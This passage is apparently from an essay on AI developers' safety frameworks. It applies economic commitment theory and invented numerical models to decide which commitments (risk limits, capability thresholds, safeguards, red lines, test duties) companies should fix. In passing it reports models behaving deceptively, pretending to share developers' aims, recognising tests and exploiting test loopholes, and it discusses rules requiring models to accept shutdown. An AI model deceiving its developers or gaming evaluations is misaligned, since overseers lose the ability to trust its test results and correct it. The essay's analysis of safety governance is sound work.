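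One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government might announce that it will never build levees, but people know it will change its mind once the houses are up, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. The government never misjudges what is best in the circumstances, yet a law against building on the plain would have produced a better result. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everybody use it freely, but few people would invest in inventions if they expected governments to allow this.

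Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In the theories they discuss, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive constant. For any given level of expected inflation, the government can create some jobs by letting prices rise a little faster, and a government that does what is best at the time will do so. People foresee this and expect the higher inflation from the start. Then xᵉ equals x, unemployment stays at u*, and the country has more inflation but no more jobs than if the government had been unable to let prices rise faster.

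The problem arises because policymakers cannot go back and influence decisions that other people made earlier in expectation of the policy. Kydland and Prescott stress that it is "not due to myopia", since policymakers may take the entire future into account. Lohmann (2003) notes in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that even a benevolent dictator would face this problem.

AI developers can face the same problem, because safeguards take time to build. Painter argues that an if-then commitment leads companies to hire security and safety staff, because their leaders realise that unfinished safeguards could delay the next model. This only works if the leaders expect the company to keep the commitment. Otherwise, they will put the staff and money elsewhere. When a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards will be unfinished, and waiting for them will be very expensive. A conscientious manager may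 then conclude, perhaps correctly, that releasing the model is the best remaining option, just as the government was right to build the levees.

### Whether a company can bind itself with a policy it can rewrite

Sceptics object that a company whose board can amend its safety framework has not bound itself to anything. Schelling's lecture supports this objection. "One may not contract with himself", he wrote, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Someone who promises herself never to smoke can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Schelling calls such a promise a vow and notes that it has no legal standing.

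A public promise can still bind if other people can make it expensive to break. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

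Schelling also described people who pledge their reputation. For this to work, others must be able to see both the original position and the final outcome. A company that promises to filter biological questions stakes little reputation on the promise if nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter is running.

Lohmann built a theory of institutions on this idea. Central banks constrain governments even though governments create them and could abolish them. She attributes this to an "audience cost", the penalty that voters, investors or other governments impose on a politician who breaks a commitment. She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes in church in front of their relatives. The man and woman at dinner can easily disagree later about what, if anything, they promised, whereas the couple in church made a clear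 promise before an audience that will hold them to it.

According to Lohmann, a mass electorate can punish a broken commitment severely but can hardly tell good excuses from bad ones, while experts can make fine distinctions but may be too few to do much damage. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target, explained why to an expert audience, and kept its reputation. French voters would have been less understanding if their government had devalued the franc against the German mark, even though German unification could have justified doing so.

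Most close readers of safety frameworks are researchers, officials and journalists. They can often tell whether a company dropped a safeguard because of a good trial or because of a competitor, but few of them can do much to reduce its revenue. A voluntary framework therefore binds a company somewhat, but less than its wording suggests. The Carnegie Endowment primer warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies, in the long run, from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

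Harsher consequences for breaking a promise also discourage people from making one. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) gives this as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments on exchange rates. Similarly, if critics treat every revision of a safety framework as a betrayal, AI developers may promise less in the next one.

Elster came to doubt that the story of Ulysses fits politics. Many writers, starting with Spinoza, had argued that political communities adopt constitutions to protect themselves from their own unwise decisions. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also constrained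 others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

Seip's remark applies to many safety commitments, since a chief executive who writes a strict framework may mostly be binding a successor or the sales department. Such a commitment can still be justified, but whereas Ulysses may bind himself for his own good, a manager who binds colleagues must show that they would otherwise harm somebody. That is fairly easy for a commitment about biological weapons, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company and have no say in its decisions.

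### Commitment and flexibility

If temptation were the only problem, the best solution would be to remove every later choice. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies what to do when a person also expects to learn something useful. In the model, a person plans how much to save before she can know how urgently she will need money. She knows that she will find this out later, and that her later self will give too little weight to the future whatever her needs turn out to be.

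If outsiders could verify how urgent her needs were, she could sign a contract that let her spend more only in a real emergency, and temptation would do no harm. But only she can see her needs, and she reports them when she is tempted to spend. The best plan always treats everyone who reports a need above a certain level the same way, because people at the top of the range would always spend more than their earlier selves wanted. Under certain conditions, the plan only sets a minimum level of savings and leaves people free to save more.

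Both results apply to safety frameworks. Evidence that outsiders can check is more useful than evidence that only the company sees, because the company can promise in advance to act on it and others can hold the company to that promise. A company can also fix a commitment as a minimum. If it has bound itself never to loosen the filter without good evidence, it can still tighten the filter the same day that new facts show it is too weak.

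Checking the facts usually costs something. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) examines how a supervisor should limit an agent's spending when she can pay for an audit that reveals the agent's true needs. If audits are cheap enough, her best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may spend freely up to a limit, and can exceed it only by requesting an audit that confirms the need. The possibility of an audit also restrains agents with smaller needs, since they can no longer pretend to have an emergency. Auditing everyone is never optimal, however cheap it is. When audits cost more, the best rule can be to audit only middling requests, but this requires a supervisor who will stick to decisions that look wasteful once she knows the facts. A supervisor who cannot do that should use a threshold with an escape clause whenever she uses audits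 at all.

Governments already use such rules. Halac and Yared describe Germany's limits on public borrowing, which until 2010 allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later rule allows them for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control that have a major impact on its finances. Parliament must approve each exception and a plan for repaying the extra debt. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a similar structure in international trade rules. Governments may set tariffs as they like below an agreed cap, but must prove that circumstances justify exceeding it.

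An escape clause can also work without an audit if using it is unpleasant. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, correct two of Amador and colleagues' results and show that "money-burning", an option that deliberately wastes resources, can be part of the best plan. The waste discourages people from using the exit unless they badly need it. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can override him if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty is large enough to protect the banker. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overridden. The government therefore gets flexibility without ever incurring the penalty.

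The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests an escape clause for voluntary safety commitments: a company could stop adhering if someone who doesn't adhere is close to building more capable models. As worded, the clause would do little to prevent abuse, because the company could use it without giving anything up or getting anyone's consent. Painter describes a version that is harder to abuse. A company may continue if it thinks the risk is already intolerably high and that stopping would only make it worse, but it must notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger is now real. A company that merely wanted to ship a product would be reluctant to make those statements.

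### An illustrative model

A small calculation shows when making a commitment fixed is worth the loss of flexibility. The numbers are invented and are not estimates of the risk from any real company or model.

Suppose a company's promise to use a safeguard depends on a factual premise. At review, the premise still holds with probability *p*. If it holds and the company loosens the commitment, the expected harm is *H*. If the premise has failed and the company keeps the commitment, it loses *D* through wasted money, delay and refused customers. Under a revisable rule, the reviser always correctly loosens the commitment when the premise has failed, but also wrongly loosens it with probability *b* when the premise still holds.

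A fixed rule goes wrong only when the premise has failed, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*D*. A revisable rule goes wrong only when the premise holds and the reviser misreads the facts, so its expected loss is *pbH*. Fixing is better when

*b* > (1 − *p*)*D* / (*pH*)

Suppose *p* is 0.8, *H* is 100 and *D* is 20. The fixed rule has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The revisable rule has an expected loss of 0.8 × *b* × 100 = 80*b*, which is more than 4 whenever *b* is more than 5%. So even with a one in five chance that the premise will fail, the company should make the commitment fixed unless its reviser would wrongly loosen it less than 5% of the time when the premise holds. The threshold is this low because the harm from wrongly loosening the commitment is five times the waste from a pointless safeguard, and the premise is four times as likely to hold as to fail.

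An escape clause can do better than the fixed rule if it prevents enough wrong exits. Suppose each use costs 5, perhaps for an outside review, and the cost and scrutiny cut *b* to 2%. The expected loss from wrong exits is then 0.8 × 0.02 × 100 = 1.6. The company uses the clause when the premise has failed (probability 0.2) and when it exits wrongly (probability 0.016), which adds 0.216 × 5 = 1.08. The total is about 2.7, compared with 4 for the fixed rule. If the clause cut *b* only to 4%, the total would be about 4.4, and the company would do better with the fixed rule.

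The next table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the probability that the premise still holds.

| Probability that the premise holds | Loss from a fixed rule | Fixing beats free revision if *b* is above | Loss with the escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5% | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 1 | about 1% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 2.1 |

The bottom row describes a basic commitment. No fact could overturn it, so its premise cannot fail and nothing is lost by fixing it. It doesn't follow that nonbasic commitments should be left open, because every other row describes a nonbasic commitment that is worth fixing if the reviser is unreliable enough. With the table's numbers, an escape clause does more harm than good once the premise is more than about 88% likely to hold, because the harm from occasional wrong exits then outweighs the benefit of flexibility.

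Two cautions apply to the bottom row. First, nobody can show that a judgment is basic, so a drafter can only say that *p* seems close to 1, and even a small chance of error matters if *D* is very large. For example, the filter's author would not want her rule to exclude the life-saving treatment that her colleague imagined. Second, the model includes only the harm from a failed premise. A judgment that is basic but noncompulsive can still be outweighed by another reason, and a fixed rule would prevent the company from acting on that reason.

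In the model, *H* and *D* also fall on the same people, but in practice the company bears most of *D* and strangers suffer most of *H*. Suppose the company would bear only 10 of the 100 units of harm. Counting only its own losses, it should bind itself only if it expected to misread the facts more than half the time, while society as a whole would want it bound if it misread them more than 5% of the time. This difference is a reason not to leave the decision to the company, and it fits Seip's remark about binding others.

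The model has only one review, so it leaves out learning. A company that leaves a commitment open this year can still make it binding next year, when it knows more, which is a reason to wait. But the pressure usually grows as a product nears release, and a company that waits may no longer be willing to bind itself.

Rivals don't react in the model either. They might copy a commitment that they believe is firm, or they might use the delay to get ahead. If they release AI systems with the same ability, the safeguard protects fewer people and *H* falls. The model also omits the effect that Kydland and Prescott emphasised. Staff who know that the company won't abandon its commitment may finish the safeguards sooner, which makes a fixed commitment easier to keep than the model assumes.

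### Early mistakes and distorted tests

A company that makes a binding commitment early may be committing itself to a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment primer said in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards of the time could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Lohmann, writing about central banks, argues more generally that people can expect something unforeseen to happen, so they should design institutions on the assumption that their models of the economy may be wrong. She borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, which means a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives.

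The objection is correct when the premise is unreliable, which the model represents as a low *p*. If the premise had only an even chance of remaining true, the company should fix the commitment only if it expected its reviser to go wrong more than one time in five. But the objection applies more strongly to some parts of a framework than to others. A particular set of multiple-choice questions about biology may be useless within a year, whereas the belief that thieves who copy an AI model's weights can strip out its refusals is more likely to remain true. An early mistake also does less harm if the company has fixed only a minimum, because it can then strengthen a weak safeguard without breaking the commitment.

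Rigid promises may also distort safety work. If a company cannot change what happens when a model reaches a threshold, people who want to release the model have a strong incentive to find that it hasn't reached it. Painter worried in 2025 that models would become capable of dangerous things while companies made "half-spirited efforts" to justify the claim that they weren't. He blamed the speed of progress, not rigid promises, but rigidity would add to the temptation to make that claim. He also thought a company's public account of its tests could easily become a description of interesting experiments. To support a claim that a model is harmless, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it fails.

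To include this in the model, let *t* be the extra probability that testers wrongly clear a dangerous model because the rule is fixed. This adds *ptH* to the fixed rule's expected loss, so with the original numbers, fixing is better only when *b* is more than 5% plus *t*. If the fixed rule led testers to clear three more of every hundred dangerous models, the break-even point would rise from 5% to 8%. Fixing a commitment achieves little if the pressure moves from the people who revise the text to the people who run the tests, so a company that fixes one should also protect its testers from that pressure or use outside testers.

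Firm commitments can also divert effort. Painter reports hearing that a developer with about thirty employees might have to stop its research and put everybody to work on security to meet the proposed standards. The lost research counts toward *D* only if the danger turns out to be unreal, because the commitment was meant to divert effort to security if the danger was real.

### Commitments nobody made in 2020

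Companies might make promises now and break them later. Some people who worry about AI think a more serious failure has already happened, because nobody made the promises in time. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which developers would put in place whatever they would have promised if they had written commitments several years ago.

Such a commitment, if written in 2020, might well have required developers to pause if a model appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come very close, but developers have not adopted a general pause. Proponents think they should pause at least until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and developers have fully implemented them. They don't think it matters much if a model fell slightly short of one of these conditions, because developers should pause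 when a system looks potentially dangerous.

On this argument, people can misread the facts without dishonesty or commercial pressure, because they get used to gradual change. A result that would have alarmed researchers in 2020 may seem ordinary to those who have watched models approach it month by month, and they may move the threshold without noticing.

As a guide to action, though, the proposal depends heavily on guesses about what people would have written. Anyone writing a retroactive commitment already knows which lines models have crossed and can choose those lines. People writing in 2020 might also have relied on premises that turned out to be false. For example, they might have assumed that any model able to deceive its developers could also do great damage. Evidence that much weaker models can deceive would then be a proper reason to revise the commitment. People in 2020 were free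 of today's pressures but knew less, so their judgment cannot settle the matter by itself.

The proposal is more convincing as a requirement to give reasons. Someone who thinks a line drawn in 2020 no longer matters should be able to name the premise that failed and the evidence against it. Saying only that behaviour beyond the line is now normal gives no reason to think the line was in the wrong place. Companies can make this check much easier for their successors by writing down now which future results would alarm them, what they would do in response, and why.

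## Choosing what to fix: risk limits, capability thresholds, safeguards or red lines

A company that has decided to make a fixed safety commitment must still choose what to fix. The biological filter was meant to protect people from mass death, and a framework could serve that purpose in several ways. It could state how much risk the company will accept, how capable a model may become before it needs extra safeguards, which safeguards the company will use, what its models must never do, or which tests must come before a release. These commitments depend on different facts, some of which change within months. A company that fixes the wrong one will later have to break its promise or keep a promise that no longer protects anybody.

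### Risk limits

A risk limit is the largest probability or expected amount of harm that a company will accept. One example, from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Because such a limit refers to the harm itself, it still makes sense when models, attackers and safeguards change.

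Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of the risk from AI are unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes a similar view in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), citing the lack of historical data and the possibility of failures nobody has seen before. It adds that choosing a limit involves difficult trade-offs between values, which companies should not settle alone.

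Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the thresholds when deciding about a model. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies should use the limits more directly. This arrangement also helps a drafter separate what is fixed from what is revisable. The drafter can fix the limit, which is how much harm the company is willing to risk, and leave the threshold open to revision because it also depends on current knowledge.

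### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. Without help from AI, each group has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 a year. A new model would raise each group's chance to 0.2% and expected deaths to 200 a year, an increase of 100.

The company has promised that no model will add more than 20 expected deaths. If a model would add *A* expected deaths without the safeguard and the limit is *L*, the safeguard must remove at least 1 − *L*/*A* of the added risk. Here *A* is 100, so the safeguard must remove at least 1 − 20/100, or 80%.

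New evidence then shows that the model raises each group's chance only to 0.15%. This adds 50 expected deaths, so a safeguard that removes 60% of them is enough. The company can switch to a cheaper filter without breaking its promise, because the limit hasn't changed. If the evidence had shown that the model raised the chance to 0.3%, the company would have needed a stricter safeguard that removed 90% of the added risk.

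If the evidence stays the same but managers raise the limit from 20 to 50 expected deaths, a safeguard that removes half of the original 100 is enough.

| Each group's chance of success with the model | Added expected deaths a year | Share a safeguard must remove if the limit is 20 | Share if the limit is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 50 | 60% | none |
| 0.2% | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 200 | 90% | 75% |

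Customers would see a filter that blocks less in both cases. But in one case the company has learned something about attackers, and in the other it has decided to accept up to 30 more expected deaths a year. No study of attackers could justify that decision. The company would have to argue that it is acceptable to impose more risk on strangers than it used to think. If it made both changes at once, it could remove the filter altogether, and if only the filter were described in its framework, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the change came from evidence.

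### Is the limit itself nonbasic?

Most people who accept a limit of 20 expected deaths would probably choose another number if certain facts changed, even though the limit looks like a pure value judgment. Koessler and colleagues discuss several such facts, including the model's benefits, the cost of reducing the risk, the risk people already face and what rival models allow. A colleague could ask the limit's author whether she would still insist on 20 if the model helped doctors save 5,000 lives a year. If she would choose a higher limit, her judgment is nonbasic. If she instead says that a company may not expose people to more risk than this without their consent, however much others gain, her colleague has not yet found a fact that would change her mind.

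Rival models create a harder problem. Suppose a model that anyone can download already raises each group's chance to 0.18%. Compared with a world that contains that model, the company's own model adds only 0.02 percentage points, or 20 expected deaths a year. It therefore meets the limit of 20 without any safeguard, even though nobody has changed the limit.

The company can make this argument honestly, since attackers who can download the rival's model gain little from another one. But the rival can make the same argument. Each company can then truthfully report that it adds no more than 20 expected deaths, while the two models together add 100. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

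A company that fixes a limit should therefore also fix the baseline, for example by measuring added risk against what attackers could do without any AI model. But the company may then have to pay for a filter that protects hardly anyone once a rival has released the same ability. An escape clause is a better remedy for this than a movable baseline, because to use it the company would have to say publicly that it was relying on the rival's behaviour.

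Although the risk limit is a nonbasic judgment for most people, it is a good candidate for a fixed commitment. Most of what a company learns from month to month concerns novices, filters and attackers. This evidence changes which safeguards the limit requires, but gives no reason to change the limit itself. Evidence about the model's benefits is relevant to the limit, but the company is poorly placed to judge that evidence because it sells the model. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to set such limits.

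A stated risk limit also makes any later weakening visible, but few companies have one. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

### Capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum defines capability thresholds as capabilities at which, without safeguards, a model may pose unacceptable risk. Because this definition depends on which risks are unacceptable, anyone who sets a capability threshold has already assumed a risk limit, even if they have not written it down.

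In the invented example, the company can calculate the capability threshold from the risk limit. With ten groups and 10,000 deaths per attack, the limit of 20 added deaths allows each group's chance of success to rise by 20 / (10 × 10,000) = 0.0002. A model crosses the threshold when it raises that chance by more than one fifth, from 0.1% to above 0.12%. If there were only five groups, the company could allow an increase of two fifths. Because the threshold depends on facts about attackers as well as on the limit, a company should recalculate it when those facts change.

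Developers like thresholds because their staff can prepare for them. But it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on thresholds as a tool for governments.

The least durable part of a threshold is the test that shows whether a model has reached it. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it can no longer cite those tests as evidence that the risk is low. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers may overlook a dangerous ability. If a company had fixed a pass mark on one of these tests as its threshold, it would now be committed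 to an uninformative measure.

### A trial with 153 novices

Testers can get better evidence by watching people work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which used a harmless virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, took part in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

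Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of their five tasks were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other results favoured the group with AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models multiplied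 the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial was too small for its purpose because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and they had only four hours of training with the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

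A manager who wanted to drop the biological filter could still cite this trial. The filter's author said she would reconsider if novices with the model did no better than novices without it, and they did not (5.2% with the model, 6.6% without). But the result is also compatible with a large effect. If the pooled estimate applied to the attackers in the invented example, which is a big assumption, the model would add 32 expected deaths a year, and the safeguard would have to prevent about 38% of them. The company would need no safeguard at the bottom of the interval, but at the top the model would add 135 expected deaths a year and the safeguard would have to prevent about 85% of them.

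The author should therefore have asked for more than a trial that finds no difference, because smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference. She could require a trial that rules out an increase of more than one fifth, the threshold in the example, though this is a demanding standard. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such an increase.

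They would also need to be quick. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and the researchers published their results six months after it ended. Anthropic says it also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It later cited this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its framework.

A company can decide in advance how to treat a model when tests can't settle whether it has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company could make this practice a fixed rule by treating a model as above the threshold until good evidence shows that it is below. Such a rule rests on the belief that releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying a safe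 one, and it remains usable when a particular test goes out of date.

### Named safeguards

A commitment can also name the protection itself, as in "do not release this model without a filter on biological questions". Engineers then know what to build, and an inspector can easily check whether it is running. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are filters of this kind. In May 2025, it switched on the stricter safeguards that include them.

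A commitment to a specific safeguard depends on more facts than a commitment to a risk limit or capability threshold does. It makes sense only if the model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard, the safeguard works, and engineers haven't found anything better. For example, a company that has promised to use a particular filter could keep its promise without protecting anyone if attackers learn to get around the filter. If engineers find a way to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, the company would still have to pay for a filter it no longer needs.

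These facts are hardest to foresee for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic originally described the safeguards for its next models in detail and left those for models several generations away largely undefined. Other developers specify even less. Stelling and colleagues found that they tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so outsiders have little to assess before the danger arises.

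A company can avoid both problems by fixing what a safeguard must achieve and leaving the choice of tool open. For example, it might require that expert testers who spend a week attacking the system get a dangerous answer in at most 2% of attempts. The company should derive this figure from its risk limit and revise it as evidence about attackers improves. It can still name the filter as its current way of meeting the requirement, and promise to replace it only with something that does at least as well on the same test.

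### Red lines

A red line rules out a capability, behaviour or use without exception. In Sen's terms it is compulsive, since no other reason may outweigh it, but it need not be basic. For example, someone may support an absolute ban on AI systems that copy themselves to other computers only because she believes nobody could regain control of the copies.

On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety, who said the aim was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harms instead of reacting to a major incident.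 He also argued that nations which cannot yet agree on what to do with AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do."

Both points have some force. Governments often write safety rules after an accident has shown what went wrong, and it would be terrible to wait for an engineered pandemic to show it. Very large harm also favours a fixed rule in the calculation given earlier, even if its premise is somewhat doubtful. The members of Robbins's committee might never agree on what AI is for, but each could oppose an engineered pandemic for his own reasons.

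AI researchers are less sure that red lines would work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

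One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about. A company can measure a benchmark score exactly, but the score may have little to do with whether AI research is getting out of control. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but the term might cover ordinary software that speeds up other software. Interviewees also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

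They disagreed about timing as well. One former employee of a leading AI company said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A researcher at such a company expected that AI might cross a line and that this would not matter much. Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines are crude, but this makes them easier to trust because managers have little room to reinterpret them.

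Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, and some who were sceptical of red lines preferred it as an alternative. They suggested, for example, requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research. Such reports would help governments notice danger, but governments would still have to decide how to respond, so reporting duties and red lines can work together.

The study can't show how common these opinions are, because only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, the sample was not random, and only one researcher developed the categories for sorting the answers. The objections also apply more to some red lines than to others. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if AI crosses it, and they asked about a capability. Such a red line is a capability threshold with a drastic consequence, so it has the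 same measurement problems as other thresholds.

Inspectors could apply a ban on a use, such as the rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, without measuring how capable a model is. They would instead have to find out how an army has organised its chain of command, which is difficult for other reasons. According to the Wikipedia article *Global call for AI red lines*, the letter mentions AI in nuclear warfare, lethal autonomous weapons and autonomous replication as things that governments might ban, but doesn't call for any specific red line. Negotiators will still have to specify what is banned, which will probably be easier for uses than for capabilities.

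### Rules for models without an "if"

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in draft on 14 September 2026, contains related commitments. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a September 2026 article in THE Journal, reports some of the code's rules, including that models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task.

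These rules have no capability threshold. A model must accept shutdown whether or not it has passed a biology test, so nobody has to show that it is dangerous before the rule applies. This is an advantage over an if-then commitment, which depends on a disputed measurement made shortly before a release. Following the rule also sacrifices little while models are weak.

A rule stated without an "if" can still rest on a nonbasic judgment. An engineer may support the shutdown rule only because nobody can yet tell whether a model's own judgment deserves trust, and she would relax it if researchers found a reliable way to check. The company still has a good reason to fix the rule, because it would be assessing whether its own models deserve more freedom, and customers may pay it more for models that need less supervision. The engineer's willingness to relax the rule is a reason to add an escape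 clause that requires evidence from outside the company.

A rule for models also differs from a promise about what a company will do. Microsoft cannot guarantee that a model will accept shutdown, but it can promise to train the model to do so, test whether it does, and withhold it if it doesn't. Without such a promise, the company could still sell a model that broke the rule. The code is also still a draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page text is to guide development from 2027, and *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) notes that it applies to the company's in-house models.

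### Duties of procedure

Some commitments require the company to test each model before release, publish the results, or let a named person make the final decision, without specifying how much risk is acceptable or which safeguard to use. These commitments depend less on facts about attackers or models than any others a framework can contain. For example, a company has reason to test a model whether or not it expects to find danger.

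The duty to test rests on the premise that tests reveal something, and the findings of Bengio and colleagues on models that recognise tests cast some doubt on that premise. But if a test stops working, the sensible response is to find a better one. A company should therefore keep the duty to test fixed but let the list of tests change. Outsiders can also check with little effort whether a company has met most procedural duties, because a missing report is easier to notice than an underestimated risk. Finally, the company needs test results so that it has good reasons when it revises its thresholds and safeguards.

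A company can fulfil all its procedural duties and still release a dangerous model. It could test the model, publish an alarming result and start selling the model on the same day. The duties protect people only if the framework also specifies which results would stop the release.

### How firmly developers promised to halt

Stelling and colleagues looked for this kind of sentence, among others, when they scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers did not make clear who had the final decision or could veto a release. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and a developer that has promised only to consider a pause can continue without breaking its promise.

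The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework that one of them had helped write and that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored the documents rather than the companies' conduct, so a company with a vague document may still behave well. Stronger wording was evidently possible, though, because a developer that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

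At least one of these texts has since become weaker on halting. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the highest score, dropped its promise to pause. Its current framework requires it to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The 2025 scores may therefore not reflect how firmly a company now promises to stop, so it helps to check its current framework as well.

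A firm promise to halt with a narrow escape clause is a better way to stay flexible than vague wording, because it lets the company continue only for the reasons it has stated rather than for any reason. The company can make the promise depend on few facts by writing, "If the safeguards do not keep a model within the risk limit, we will not release it." If evidence later shows that the model is within the limit, the promise no longer prevents its release.

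### Ten typical commitments, sorted

In the table below, "fix" means that a company should make a commitment hard to loosen, with an escape clause where the table mentions one. The company may tighten any commitment at any time. The numbers come from the invented example.

| Commitment | Facts that could overturn it | Fix or leave open | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model may add more than 20 expected deaths a year. | The model's benefits; the cost of reducing the risk | Fix | Evidence about attackers changes the safeguard, so only an open argument about values or benefits should change the limit. |
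| We measure added risk against what attackers could do without AI. | Rivals have already released the same ability. | Fix, with an escape clause | A movable baseline would loosen the limit without changing the number. |
| A model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' success rate by more than one fifth. | The number of attackers; the deaths per attack | Leave open | The company should recalculate the threshold from the limit when these facts change. |
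| A model is below the threshold if it fails this set of biology questions. | The questions do not predict success in a laboratory. | Leave open | Such tests can lose their value within a year or two. |
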